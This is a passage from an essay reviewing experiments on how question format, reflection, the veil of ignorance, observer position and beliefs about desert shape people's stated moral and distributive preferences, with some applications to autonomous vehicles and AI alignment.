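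Users' slider settings matched the strong preferences in their choices about species, number of lives, age and lawfulness. Their choices had shown only weak preferences about gender, fitness, protecting pedestrians and avoiding intervention, and for these the most common slider position was the middle. Awad and colleagues count both patterns as agreement. They find a clear gap only for social status, where users' choices had favoured higher-status characters but on the slider users most often asked for equal treatment.

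This is closer to a comparison of intuitive preferences with considered judgements than anything in Bigman and Gray's studies, because the same people gave both answers. The gap for status is especially convincing because each slider started at the position the user's own choices implied, so anyone who wanted equality had to move it. The agreement on age is less convincing because some people probably left the slider near where they found it. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern among users who had moved each slider, but even these people may have moved it only slightly.

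Status may also not be the only attribute on which people's choices differ from what they say should be chosen. The original paper reported clear preferences for women and for fit people, but the most common answer on the sliders was that neither sex nor fitness should count. These results agree only if a weak preference is close enough to none, and it is not close enough for a car that would act on it.

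There is little left to dispute about status. Awad and colleagues say that users would probably be unhappy if anyone acted on the bias towards people of higher status. Yet researchers still use the weights from the forced choices as a standard. For example, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of AI systems that produce text, measures how well a model agrees with people by its distance from the Moral Machine's nine human weights, including the one for status. If two models are otherwise alike, the one that favours executives as much as the site's users did scores better than the one that ignores status, even though those users most often asked for status to be ignored.

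*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) takes its benchmark from national versions of the same weights, rescaled so that the country with the weakest preference gets 0 and the country with the strongest gets 1. On status, Mexico gets 0.63, the United States 0.52, China 0.43 and Japan 0.37. These scores only compare countries with each other, so we cannot tell from them whether people in any country think status should count at all. For example, Japan's score of 0.00 for saving more lives rather than fewer means only that the preference was weaker there than anywhere else.

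### Impartiality needs a rule

Suppose a self-driving car should ignore gender. It is heading for a woman and can avoid her only by swerving into a man. Treating them equally does not settle whether the car should swerve.

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, in a sense taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert. A choice is impartial with respect to gender if gender has no influence on it. This rules out some reasons for a decision but doesn't settle the decision, so impartiality has to be combined with a rule for acting. Suppose a car will kill a woman unless it swerves and kills a man. It could choose between them at random, or it could stay on course and kill the woman because she happens to be in the way. Both rules are impartial with respect to gender, but only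 choosing at random gives the man and the woman equal chances.

A single rule may not be enough. In another of their examples, a car will kill a mother and her child unless it swerves left, killing only the child, or right, killing only the mother. Both die if the car's rule is never to swerve, and both die a third of the time if it chooses at random among all three options. To avoid this, the car must first narrow the options to those that save the most lives and then choose between them at random.

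Paulo and colleagues asked 102 people about three dilemmas: a man or a woman, a doctor or a homeless person, and a child or an elderly person. Each dilemma came in three versions, with a different impartial rule as the third option. Participants chose the impartial option 76% of the time when the rule was to stay on course, 67% when it was to choose at random, and 61% when it was to alternate between the two kinds of victim. Paulo and colleagues conclude that staying on course is the most attractive rule, but some of its appeal may have nothing to do with impartiality, since many people think it worse to cause a death by swerving than by doing nothing.

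The dilemma affected people's choices more than the rule did. The table compares the share of people who chose the equal or impartial option in this study with the shares in Bigman and Gray's first two studies.

| Third option | Ignore gender | Ignore age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a specific impartial rule | 89.5% | 41.2% |

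A large majority wants impartiality on gender, however the question describes it. The same is true of status, where 73.5% chose the impartial option in the study by Paulo and colleagues, even though doctors are useful to other people in ways that executives may not be. On age, the more concretely the option describes what the car would do, the fewer people choose it. The samples differ, and with only 102 participants the last figure could easily be off by ten points, but that would not bring it near 77%. A government asking whether the public would let cars favour children could get either answer by choosing the wording.

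### Principles and choices about income

In research on income, it is less obvious which of a person's answers reflects careful thought. She can state a principle, such as that inequality should be as small as possible, and then choose a distribution that seems to violate it. She may be repeating a slogan she has never tested, or she may have chosen carelessly.

In *Non-selfish behavior*, Hargreaves Heap, Matakos and Weber (2022) gave both tasks to 2,408 people in Britain, the United States and Europe. Participants read about a group whose members had earned money by answering a quiz. The participants picked one of four principles for distributing the group's income and then one of four distributions, each designed to match a principle. The table lists incomes from the fifth of the group that did worst in the quiz to the fifth that did best.

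| Principle | Matching incomes (£) | Supporters who chose these incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise inequality | 30, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 18.9% |
| Allow only inequalities that help the worst off | 40, 40, 50, 60, 80 | 68.9% |
| Reward ability and talent | 20, 30, 40, 70, 110 | 16.6% |
| Maximise average income | 20, 30, 50, 70, 110 | 16.4% |

About 14% of participants had chosen the principle that favours the worst off, but half of participants chose the distribution that matched it. Participants who had chosen other principles picked the distribution that matched their principle less often than they would have by choosing at random.

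The mismatch is smaller than these figures suggest. Among those who wanted to minimise inequality, 62.5% chose 40, 40, 50, 60 and 80. This distribution has the same total as the one that supposedly matched their principle, and is slightly more equal by Atkinson's formula with e = 2. Anyone who judges inequality mainly by how the poorest are doing could consistently choose it. Among those who wanted to reward talent, 42.4% chose the distribution with the highest average, which differs from the one matched to their principle only in giving the middle fifth an extra £10. But 34.4% of this group chose the distribution that favours the worst off, which is hard to reconcile with paying people exclusively for ability because it cuts the top performers' income from £110 to £80.

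Hargreaves Heap and colleagues think people follow social norms when they choose a distribution. They offered participants a 50p bonus for guessing which distribution most others had chosen, and 49% guessed the one that favours the worst off. Of these, 76.6% had chosen it themselves. Perceived norms predicted choices much better than principles did. If this explanation is right, adding up the choices would mainly measure what people think others approve of. The researchers warn against treating such choices as preferences in a social welfare function.

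But people who like a distribution may also assume that others like it. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues repeated the experiment with the guess before the choice and found the same pattern, so participants were not simply guessing whatever they had just picked. They may still have had a favourite already when they guessed. A more useful finding from the repeat was that people who felt confident about their principle were more likely to follow it, so those who abandoned it may never have held it firmly.

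None of these participants learned that their answers conflicted. Andersson, Lambrecht and Miettinen (2023), in *Personal and societal conflict of distributive principles and preferences*, told people when their answers conflicted and asked what they wanted to change. They recruited 2,295 people in Britain and asked each to accept or reject one of five principles, chosen at random. Participants then made eight choices, as outside observers, between two income distributions for ten strangers. The researchers had designed the pairs to tempt people into breaking the principle.

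Half the participants then saw up to three of their conflicts, each shown as a principle next to the choice that broke it. They could change the principle, the choice, both or neither.

| Principle | Accepted at first | Still accepted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the higher lowest income | 49.7% | 9.8% |
| Prefer the higher total | 48.1% | 14.2% |
| Prefer the lower Gini coefficient | 27.7% | 4.7% |
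| Approve transfers from richer to poorer if nothing is lost | 54.1% | 35.0% |
| Approve such transfers even if money is lost | 40.5% | 12.8% |

Most people who saw a conflict between a principle and their choice gave up the principle and kept the choice. The exception was the principle of transfers without loss, which is close to the transfer principle that fewer than half of Amiel and Cowell's students accepted. Andersson and colleagues contrast this overall result with an earlier experiment on rules of rational decision-making, in which people whose choice broke a rule usually kept the rule and corrected the choice.

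So people do revise their views when they see a conflict, but they do not simply adjust their intuitions to fit their principles. This is a problem for anyone who hoped to get a standard by asking the public for a principle. Still, people who give up a rule may keep the concern behind it. The first principle in the table would favour raising the lowest income by one pound even if the other nine people lost thousands. A person may reject that and still care a great deal about the poorest. Andersson and colleagues also counted a principle as abandoned if a participant dropped it in even one of the three conflicts, which makes the fall in support look larger.

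Some participants may not have understood what they were accepting. The principle about the Gini coefficient got barely more support than its exact opposite, which the same people saw on another screen. Andersson, Lambrecht and Miettinen (2024) note in *Eliciting preferences over distributive justice principles*, the registration of a follow-up experiment, that people differ in how well they can apply such principles. They plan to test whether practice and feedback change which principles people prefer.

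Seeing the conflicts had little effect on opinions about policy. On a scale from 0 to 100, average agreement that society should aim to equalise incomes was 54.3 without this step and 55.4 with it. Opinions were slightly less spread out when people saw the conflicts, and Andersson and colleagues conclude that ordinary surveys may underestimate how much people agree. That conclusion is rather strong, because the narrowing was statistically significant for only one of the six policies they asked about.

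### Explaining the consequences

Health researchers have a particular reason to want more reflection, because many respondents seem willing to make everyone less healthy for the sake of equality. In one standard question, the richest fifth of the English population can expect 74 years in full health and the poorest fifth 62. Programme A adds 7 years for the rich and 3 for the poor, while Programme B adds 3 years for the rich and, at first, 8 for the poor. Respondents choose between the programmes seven times, as B's benefit to the poor falls from 8 years to 2. Anyone who still prefers B when it gives the poor 3 years would deny the rich 4 years without helping the poor, and at 2 years would leave both groups worse off than under A.

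The point at which a respondent switches to A determines her e. If she prefers B at 5 years and A at 4, her e is about 5.4, and she values a small gain for the poorest fifth (74/62)^5.4, or 2.6, times as much as the same gain for the richest. The same e would be extreme for income, since with incomes of $10,000 and $40,000 it would make the poorer person's dollar worth about 1,800 times the richer person's. The weight for health is much smaller because 62 and 74 are close together, so an e estimated for health should not be applied to income.

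For *E‐learning and health inequality aversion* (2018), Cookson, Ali and colleagues invited 60 residents of York to meetings about health inequality. Half, chosen at random, answered the usual paper questionnaire, and the other half answered an interactive version that showed how each answer would affect total health and the health gap. Everyone then watched an animated debate between characters with different views of justice and answered again.

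In the paper version, 75.9% of respondents at first gave what Cookson and colleagues call a strict egalitarian answer, meaning they placed no weight on extra health for the rich or would even sacrifice health to narrow the gap. After the video, 20.7% of the same people did. In the group with the interactive version, only 23.3% did even before the video. The median respondent still wanted to favour the poor, with an e of 10.9 in the paper version after the video and 5.4 in the interactive version.

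Perhaps most of the strict egalitarians had not noticed how much health would be lost to achieve equality, and corrected themselves once they did. A larger Dutch study, *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands* (Robson, Harlass and Brück, 2026), gives some support to this. It put the same kind of question to a representative sample of 1,101 adults and tested whether they understood it. Extreme answers were less common among the better-quality responses. The median e was 5.36, almost the same as in the interactive version in York, and 89% of participants would sacrifice some total health to reduce inequality. The median was the same whether the question called the groups rich and poor or gave them neutral names.

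But Robson and colleagues did not change anyone's understanding, so people who understood the question better may also have had different values. Their main analysis excludes 629 of the 1,101 participants for failing at least one quality check. Reweighting by age, sex and education makes the remaining 472 resemble the Dutch population in those respects, but not necessarily in how people think about fairness.

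The York experiment offers a better test. If the video and the interactive version both corrected the same misunderstanding, the paper and interactive groups should have given similar answers once everyone had seen the video. But 1 of 29 people in the paper group cared only about total health or favoured the rich, compared with 11 of 30 in the interactive group. Chance may explain part of the difference in groups this small, but at least one format seems to have steered people's answers.

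Cookson and colleagues acknowledge several ways this could have happened. The interactive slider started at the end of the scale that favoured the rich. In the video, the character who wanted strict equality was called a "Socialist", while the one who wanted to balance equality against total health was called "pragmatic" and spoke last and longest. Most people who changed their answers on paper moved towards the pragmatic view. The introductory talk about health inequality may have pushed everyone the other way before they started, in which case the original 75.9% was too high.

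The setting and wording of a question affect people's answers even when no one tries to teach them anything. Ali, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2017), in *How robust are value judgments of health inequality aversion?*, found that extreme answers were 19 percentage points less common when the question described a specific health programme rather than an abstract one. They were also 11 to 21 points less common among people who answered online than among those who attended a discussion group.

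Both reflection and steering affect people's answers here, and the evidence is stronger for some conclusions than for others. Most people do not want cars to favour people of higher status. Large majorities said so when the question was worded in several ways, and equal treatment was also the most common answer on the Moral Machine's sliders, although the same users had favoured higher-status characters when they clicked. It is also fairly safe to conclude that much of the apparent support for sacrificing everyone's health to equality disappears when people see how much health would be lost, because that support fell sharply with two quite different methods. The evidence is weaker on how much more a gain for the poor should count. In all these experiments, people gave their revised answers within a single session, so nobody knows whether they would have stood by them a month later or after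 a debate in which a different character spoke last.

This uncertainty can change who a health service treats. Suppose the service can add either 1,000 years of healthy life for the poorest fifth or 3,000 for the richest fifth, in small gains to many people. It should help the richest if it uses the weight of 2.6 from the interactive version, but the poorest if it uses the weight of 7 that people answering on paper reached after the video.

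## Choosing for oneself, behind a veil of ignorance, or as an outside observer

People's answers also depend on what they stand to lose. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed Americans about driverless cars that can save pedestrians only by sacrificing their own passengers. In one survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to kill its one passenger than ten pedestrians. In another, 259 people rated how likely they were to buy various cars, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protects its passengers, and 19 for one that would sacrifice the buyer and a relative riding along.

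A third group, of 267 people, divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. They gave a car that would kill its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people, but only 33 as a car to buy.

A regulator who wanted to follow public preferences would have to choose between these answers. Following people's buying preferences would allow cars that protect their passengers first, while following their moral judgments would ban those cars. Selfishness doesn't explain the whole gap, since a parent may refuse the self-sacrificing car because she thinks parents ought to protect their children first, which is a moral view, though not an impartial one. Respondents also disliked compulsion. The median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without a law requiring it to minimise deaths and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such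 a law could cause more deaths than it prevents by delaying a safer technology. This is a reason to be careful about passing the law, but not a reason to think that passengers matter more than pedestrians.

Suppose a buyer does not know whether she will be the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians. Her chance of being killed in such an accident is ten in eleven if cars protect their passengers and one in eleven if they sacrifice them. Even if she cares only about herself, she now has a reason to choose the car that sacrifices its passenger, which most people call more moral.

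### Harsanyi and Rawls

Behind a veil of ignorance, people choose how to distribute income, or anything else, without knowing which place in the distribution they will occupy. They may choose selfishly, because they cannot tell which choice would favour them. The economist John Harsanyi used the idea in papers of 1953 and 1955, and the philosopher John Rawls made his own version central to *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but the two drew different conclusions from it.

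Harsanyi gave the chooser an equal chance of being anyone. If society has n members, and u(y) is how good it would be for her to have income y, then the expected value of joining that society is

(1/n) × Σ u(y)

According to the standard theory of rational choice, a selfish person behind the veil picks the society in which her expected utility is highest. If she is equally likely to be anyone in that society, her expected utility equals the average utility of its members, so she chooses the same society a utilitarian would.

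Rawls denied that a person behind the veil could assume an equal chance of being in each position. People there don't know how many rich and poor positions there are or how likely they are to get one, and he thought this ignorance gives them no grounds for assigning probabilities. They are also choosing for their whole lives, and some of the alternatives could be intolerable. He concluded that they would compare societies by the worst position in each, and would accept inequalities only if these benefited the people in that position. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that nobody could live by such a rule, since a person who looked only at the worst possible outcome would never cross a street. He also saw assuming equal chances as a way of being impartial, because it gives every person's life the same weight.

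Rawls and Harsanyi disagree even about small choices. In the earlier example, a government can give two people incomes of 10 and 40, 15 and 32, or 20 and 21 thousand dollars. Rawls's rule selects 20 and 21. Harsanyi's answer depends on the utility function u. If utility rises in proportion to income, the chooser takes 10 and 40, which has the highest average. If it rises with the logarithm of income, she takes 15 and 32.

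Economists often write u(y) as y^(1−r)/(1−r), where r measures how strongly a person avoids risks with her income. Putting this into Harsanyi's expression gives Atkinson's formula divided by n, with e equal to r. If a person reasons as Harsanyi recommends, her e behind the veil is therefore her own aversion to risk. As r grows without limit, her choices approach those Rawls recommends.

There are also positions in between. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) discusses one by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which people consider their chances of being in every position, as Harsanyi's chooser does, but may give extra weight to the worse positions because they dislike risk. For example, someone might give three-quarters of the weight to the lower of two incomes. Even if every dollar is equally useful to her, she values the three outcomes at 17.5, 19.25 and 20.25, and so makes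 the same choice as Rawls.

### Groups that had to agree

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, thought that Harsanyi and Rawls could not resolve their dispute by reasoning alone, and that experiments might. With Cheryl Eavey, who worked on the early stages, they put students in the United States and Canada into groups of five, and colleagues in Warsaw did the same. Each group discussed four principles:

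- maximise the lowest income
- maximise the average income
- maximise the average, but guarantee a minimum income
- maximise the average, but limit the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

In most of the experiments the group had to agree unanimously on a principle. A random draw then gave each member an income from a distribution that fitted that principle, and the experimenters paid out a small fraction of it in real money.

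Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, one chose to maximise the lowest income and ten chose to maximise the average. About 78% chose to maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum income. The philosopher R. M. Hare had anticipated this in 1973, when he objected that Rawls's arguments support only insurance against calamity. People insure their houses against fire, but they do not give up every other advantage to make the worst outcome as good as possible.

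The agreement is less complete than it looks, because a guaranteed minimum can be set at almost any level. Setting it at zero amounts to maximising the average income, and setting it as high as a society can afford amounts to maximising the lowest income. One participant noticed this during discussion. The groups' minimums ranged from $2,000 to $24,000 a year. They averaged around $11,000 in North America and nearly $20,000 in Poland, and groups whose members favoured redistribution set higher minimums (correlation 0.67).

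Frohlich and Oppenheimer regard the amount of the minimum income as the outcome of bargaining. They think the principle itself has a claim to ethical validity, because the participants' backgrounds did not predict which principle a group would choose. But a government that wants to guarantee a minimum income has to know how much to pay, and people's ordinary politics still influenced their views on that question behind the veil. Agreement across backgrounds also doesn't show that the choice is a judgement about justice, since people may all simply dislike the thought of drawing a low income.

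On the other hand, a bad draw in the laboratory costs a student a few dollars, so the experiments could not test what people would do if they risked a lifetime of poverty. Frohlich and Oppenheimer widened the range of payoffs and also presented payoffs as losses from a $40 credit, and the groups set similar minimums. But these comparisons had only three to seven groups on each side, so they would probably have detected only a large effect.

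Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated the experiment with groups of AI agents that run on language models. Of the 33 AI groups, 29 chose the guaranteed minimum, compared with 23 of the 34 baseline human groups. The result depended on the model, though. With Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose to maximise the lowest income, compared with only four with American models. The researchers caution that similar totals do not make the agents equivalent to people. In particular, the agents had no income to lose, so their agreement is no evidence of what people would choose when their own prospects are at stake.

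### Caution or fairness

A veil in a laboratory also hides much less than Rawls's does. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* describes people behind Rawls's veil as not knowing even their own psychological dispositions, whereas a student in an experiment knows whether she is cautious. If two students have the same views about justice but one hates gambling, she will choose a more equal distribution behind the veil, and a researcher will conclude that she cares more about equality.

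To separate the two motives, experimenters compare what people choose behind a veil with what they choose in a gamble that affects nobody else. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe three such experiments. In one, Schildberg-Hörisch (2010) gave each of 167 students in Mannheim 12 units of money, all of it in the better of two positions. They could move some to the worse position, but half of what they moved was lost. Students who had an equal chance of occupying either position moved 3.5 units on average. When the positions were only the good and bad outcomes of a student's own gamble, the average was 3.1. Students who knew that they had the better position moved 1.6 on average.

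On average, then, most of what the students did behind the veil looks like insurance, but 35% of them moved more money behind the veil than in the gamble. Heufer and colleagues (2018) found similar variety among 92 students in Xiamen. Of these, 51 showed no detectable difference between the two tasks, 24 gave more to the poorer person than they had set aside for themselves in case of bad luck, and 17 gave less. The median e was 1.16 behind the veil, and the same calculation for the private gambles gave 1.04. In the third experiment, with 192 students in Alicante, Frignani and Ponti (2012) found no statistically significant difference between the two situations.

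The difference between 1.16 and 1.04 should not be read as a concern for justice, because attitudes to risk are supposed to count in Harsanyi's theory. They are meant to show how much less an extra dollar is worth to someone who already has many. They do show this if a person turns down a gamble because the extra money would do little for her. If she turns it down because she hates uncertainty, her refusal is not useful evidence about inequality, since a poor person in a real society is already poor, not uncertain about whether she will be.

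Harsanyi's argument also requires the chooser to follow the standard theory of rational choice. Bosmans and Schokkaert (2004) asked students to evaluate the jobs that two firms offered to new graduates, and only 10% to 13% gave answers that fit the theory. Harsanyi could defend his argument by saying that he was writing about rational people, but then the answers researchers collect behind a veil would not be the ones his argument requires.

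### A veil for choosing an AI assistant's rule

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, suggested that the veil could help people choose rules for AI, and argued that it works mainly by making them think about fairness. They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies. Participants harvested trees in groups of four, in fields of unequal quality, and chose a rule for an AI assistant. The assistant could either help whoever had the worst field or collect as many trees as possible by helping whoever had the best. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and the others chose behind a veil.

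In the two largest studies, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high behind the veil. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choices accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%.

This comparison favours fairness as the explanation. Participants explained their choices afterwards, and "fair" is the obvious word for a rule that helps the most disadvantaged, whatever the reason for choosing it. A general questionnaire measured their attitudes to risk, and it may be a poor guide to how people play a game about trees. In another study, participants knew that the other members of their group were bots. The veil still made them more likely to help the worst-off, although there was nobody else to be fair to, and mentions of fairness still predicted their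 choices. Caution explains these results at least as well as concern for others does.

The wording of the rules may also have contributed. When Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and let participants judge from bar charts, they could no longer detect an effect of the veil on the choice. The analysis included 196 people, so they may have missed a modest effect.

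To test whether people would keep their choices once the veil was gone, Weidinger and colleagues also moved participants to a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some participants had chosen a rule that helped the worst-off, had benefited from it, and now had a good field. Of these participants, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept the rule, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Self-interest can explain part of this gap, since many people who had known that their field was poor presumably chose the rule because it helped them, and so had reason to drop it when their field improved. The new round was also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping the rule.

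The veil does seem to reduce self-interest, since the effect held in the large studies and is what anyone would expect. It is less clear whether people behind the veil want priority for the worst-off, because they had only two rules to choose from. Neither was a guaranteed minimum, which most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups had preferred. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such a rule, and they accept that their results cannot settle which procedure for choosing AI principles is right.

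### Taking the chooser out of the distribution

An outside observer has no place in the distribution, so she runs no risk. Amiel, Cowell and Gaertner (2009), in *To be or not to be involved*, point out that Harsanyi's approach allows the evaluator to be either an uninvolved judge, such as a public official, or a person with an equal chance of every position. If both roles are merely ways of being impartial, the two evaluators ought to reach the same verdict.

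Amiel and colleagues tested this with the imaginary country of Alfaland, which now had five regions with different incomes. Some students compared distributions as outside observers, and others imagined that they would live in one of the regions, with an equal chance of each. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that the observers followed the transfer principle more often. An earlier version of the paper, *To Be or not To Be Involved* (2006), says that the differences are important and hold across cultural backgrounds, although students in Israel did not fit the general pattern.

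Traub and colleagues (2009) made the same comparison with real payments. Students in Hannover ranked twelve distributions of income, with 60 to 66 students in each role. The table shows six of these distributions, with incomes in thousands, as Schokkaert and Tarroux report them. Each distribution's score is the average number of others that students ranked below it, so the highest possible score is 11.

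| Incomes | Average income | Score behind the veil | Score from observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35, 35, 35, 45, 90 | 48 | 9.67 | 8.80 |
| 35, 35, 50, 55, 60 | 47 | 9.40 | 8.65 |
| 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 5.50 | 5.30 |
| 20, 30, 30, 30, 40 | 30 | 5.02 | 5.89 |
| 0, 30, 40, 125, 125 | 64 | 3.37 | 4.02 |
| 5, 30, 30, 30, 55 | 30 | 3.03 | 3.62 |

Both groups ranked the two distributions with the highest minimum at the top and the one with the highest average near the bottom. These results fit Rawls's theory, but they do not favour it over Harsanyi's. When e is above roughly 0.5, Atkinson's formula ranks the first distribution in the table higher than the one with an average of 64, so a mildly cautious follower of Harsanyi would rank them the same way.

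The two roles differed less here than in Alfaland. Choices agreed with the transfer principle in 58% of the relevant comparisons behind the veil and in 62% among observers, a small difference for groups of this size. The difference was larger when one distribution gave some people higher incomes than the other did and nobody a lower one. Students behind the veil preferred that distribution 92% of the time, and observers 83%. This makes sense, because a person who may end up in any position can only gain from a higher income in one of them, whereas an observer may also mind the wider gap. Schokkaert and Tarroux, citing Traub and colleagues, attribute at least some of the choices against the higher incomes to error.

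The clearest contrast comes from health. Pinto-Prades and Abellán-Perpiñán (2005) asked 300 residents of the Barcelona area about the value of different health improvements. Some chose behind a veil of ignorance, and others decided which patients a health service should treat. According to Schokkaert and Tarroux, the two groups' answers were very different, and those who decided for others gave more weight to preventing deaths.

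### Pain instead of money

Outside observers may strongly favour the worst-off even though they have nothing to fear for themselves. Zoh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, asked 68 people in South Korea to divide a painful experience among strangers. Participants first went through 20 seconds of a standard pain test with water at 4°C. They then chose repeatedly between giving one person a longer test and giving each of three or four people a shorter one. Together, the shorter tests lasted at least as long as the longer one. Participants believed one of their choices would affect real people, but this was a cover story and nobody received the pain.

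Participants chose to spread the pain 59% of the time, and on average this added 68 seconds to the total. To explain the choices, Zoh and colleagues fitted a formula that compares the two options by

(1−α) × (extra total time if the group suffers) − α × (extra time for the one person + φ)

and predicts that a participant will tend to pick the one person when the result is positive. The weight α was 0.95 on average, so a second for the worst-off person counted 19 times as much as a second of total time. The number φ was about −10, which means that people would tolerate roughly ten extra seconds for the one person before holding it against that option.

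For example, suppose a participant must choose between 120 seconds of pain for one person and 60 seconds each for three. The group would suffer 60 seconds more in total, which counts 0.05 × 60 = 3 against choosing the group. The one person would suffer 60 seconds more than any member of the group, which, after subtracting the allowance of ten, counts 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 against choosing that person. The formula therefore predicts that the participant will choose the group. If the one person would suffer only 70 seconds, the count against choosing that person drops to zero, the count against the group rises to 5.5, and the formula predicts that the participant will choose the one person.

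A weight of 0.95 overstates the participants' devotion to the worst-off, since they chose the smaller total 41% of the time. The allowance φ also differed greatly between people. Zoh and colleagues measured harm in seconds, but the second minute in icy water may well hurt more than the first. Someone who wanted only to minimise total pain might then spread the time over several people. The same problem arises with income, because money becomes less useful the more of it a person has.

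Even so, fear of drawing a bad position cannot explain these choices, because the participants were not going to be assigned one. But the contrast with Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups should not be attributed entirely to the observer's position. Zoh and colleagues' participants also divided pain rather than income, decided alone, and could not choose to minimize the total while limiting the worst-off person's share.

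### When two impartial positions disagree

People choosing behind a veil of ignorance and outside observers are both impartial, so when they disagree, a researcher cannot choose between their answers by requiring a standard to be impartial. Averaging the answers does not help either, because the first group has said what risks it would take with its own prospects, while the second has said how to treat the people who bear the result.

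Which standpoint to use depends on why public preferences are supposed to matter. If they are evidence of what is just, the observer's answers seem more relevant, because a person's taste for gambling is not evidence about justice. But the observer can favor an ideal without giving up anything herself. A supporter of Harsanyi would also object that weighing everyone's interests fairly means accepting an equal chance of being in each position. However, people in an actual society have not accepted a gamble, and a cautious student's willingness to take the same odds in Mannheim or Xiamen is no comfort to those whom a policy makes poor so that others can be rich.

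If a policy instead has to be acceptable to the people who live under it, neither position is enough. Those people know whether they are rich or poor, so somebody has to ask those who would do worst. If citizens have a right to decide, they presumably have it as voters who know their own incomes. A government that replaced their votes with the choices they would have made without knowing their incomes would overrule them, even if the procedure were fair.

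Sometimes there is no need to choose between these positions. In Hannover, both groups rejected the society with the highest average income, in which one person in five had nothing, and both ranked two fairly unequal societies above perfect equality at a lower income. A government deciding between distributions like these could cite either group. A health service could not do the same with the Barcelona results when deciding whether to spend more on preventing deaths or on improving the lives of people who are not dying, because the answer would depend on which position the respondents had occupied.

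## How beliefs about desert and existing inequality shape the answers

The students in Hannover ranked lists of incomes with no explanation of why one person had more than another. Outside the laboratory, people usually have some idea of the reason, and that reason can reverse their answer. Someone who would even out a gap between two workers if it came from a lottery prize may leave the same gap alone if one of them did more work.

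### Luck and merit

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, tested this with real earnings. They hired workers online for small tasks, paired them up, and assigned $6 to one worker in each pair and nothing to the other. Then 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians, roughly representative of their countries' populations, each decided as outside observers whether to move any of the money. For some observers, a lottery had picked the worker who got the $6. For others, the $6 had gone to the more productive worker. For a third group, a lottery had again picked the winner, but the winner lost two dollars for every dollar the other worker received.

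| Reason for the gap | Americans who split equally | Norwegians who split equally |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Lottery, with half of any transfer lost | 58.1% | 76.0% |
| Productivity | 15.3% | 35.6% |

The reason for the gap affected observers' choices far more than the cost of closing it did. The workers never learned about the first allocation, so observers were not taking money that a worker was already counting on. In a follow-up experiment, observers read that the workers did know, and the results hardly changed. More than four in five Americans gave the more productive worker more money, even though they did not know how much more that worker had done or whether effort or ability explained the difference.

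Almås and colleagues sort people by these choices. Egalitarians divide the money equally even when one worker produced more, libertarians let a lottery winner keep everything, and meritocrats accept a gap that reflects productivity but not one that reflects luck. Meritocrats are the largest group in both the United States (37.5%) and Norway (42.5%). Libertarians are more common in the United States than in Norway (29.4% against 13.8%), and egalitarians are less common (15.3% against 35.6%).

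These labels suggest firmer convictions than the choices reveal. Each observer saw only one situation, so the share of meritocrats comes from comparing different people, and nobody accepted one gap and rejected the other. A "libertarian" may simply dislike interfering. An equal split is ambiguous too. In the experiment in *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour*, observers knew only how likely it was that performance had determined the earnings. When this became less certain, most meritocrats became much more likely to split the money equally, presumably because they could not tell who deserved more. Some people fit none of the labels, including 44.3% of the MBA students in Preuss, Reyes and Somerville (2026), *Are elites meritocratic and efficiency-seeking?* These students also cared much more about the cost of redistribution than the American public does.

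*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in September 2026. The reason for the gap again mattered much more than the cost of closing it. An early presentation with the same title (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020) measures the inequality observers left in place by the Gini coefficient, which here runs from 0 for an equal split to 1 if one worker keeps everything. Replacing luck with productivity as the reason for the gap raised the coefficient by 0.26, while losing half of any transfer raised it by 0.05.

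People in different countries disagree mainly about inequality that results from luck. Norwegians left the least inequality in place and Chinese observers the most. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on the published study, majorities in China and India opposed redistributing what people had gained by chance. But participants may not all have been judging the same thing. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, says in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that in some cultures there is no such thing as luck, because everything that happens has a meaning.

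### Why no value of e fits these choices

Atkinson's formula cannot reproduce this pattern. If transfers cost nothing, the two incomes always add up to $6, and a split of $3 each ranks first for every e above zero. An observer who leaves the productive worker with more must therefore have either an e of zero, which ranks all divisions equally, or a negative e.

The lottery with costly transfers gives a very different estimate. Observers could choose incomes of 6 and 0, 4 and 1, 2 and 2, or 0 and 3. At e = 1 the formula adds up logarithms, so 4 and 1 ties with 2 and 2 (both pairs multiply to 4), and anyone who chooses 2 and 2 must have an e of at least 1. By this reasoning, 58.1% of Americans have an e of 1 or more, while the other situation implies that over 80% have an e of zero or less. Since the researchers assigned observers to the situations at random, the two figures mean that at least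 four in ten Americans would choose as if e were 1 or more in the lottery and zero or less in the other situation.

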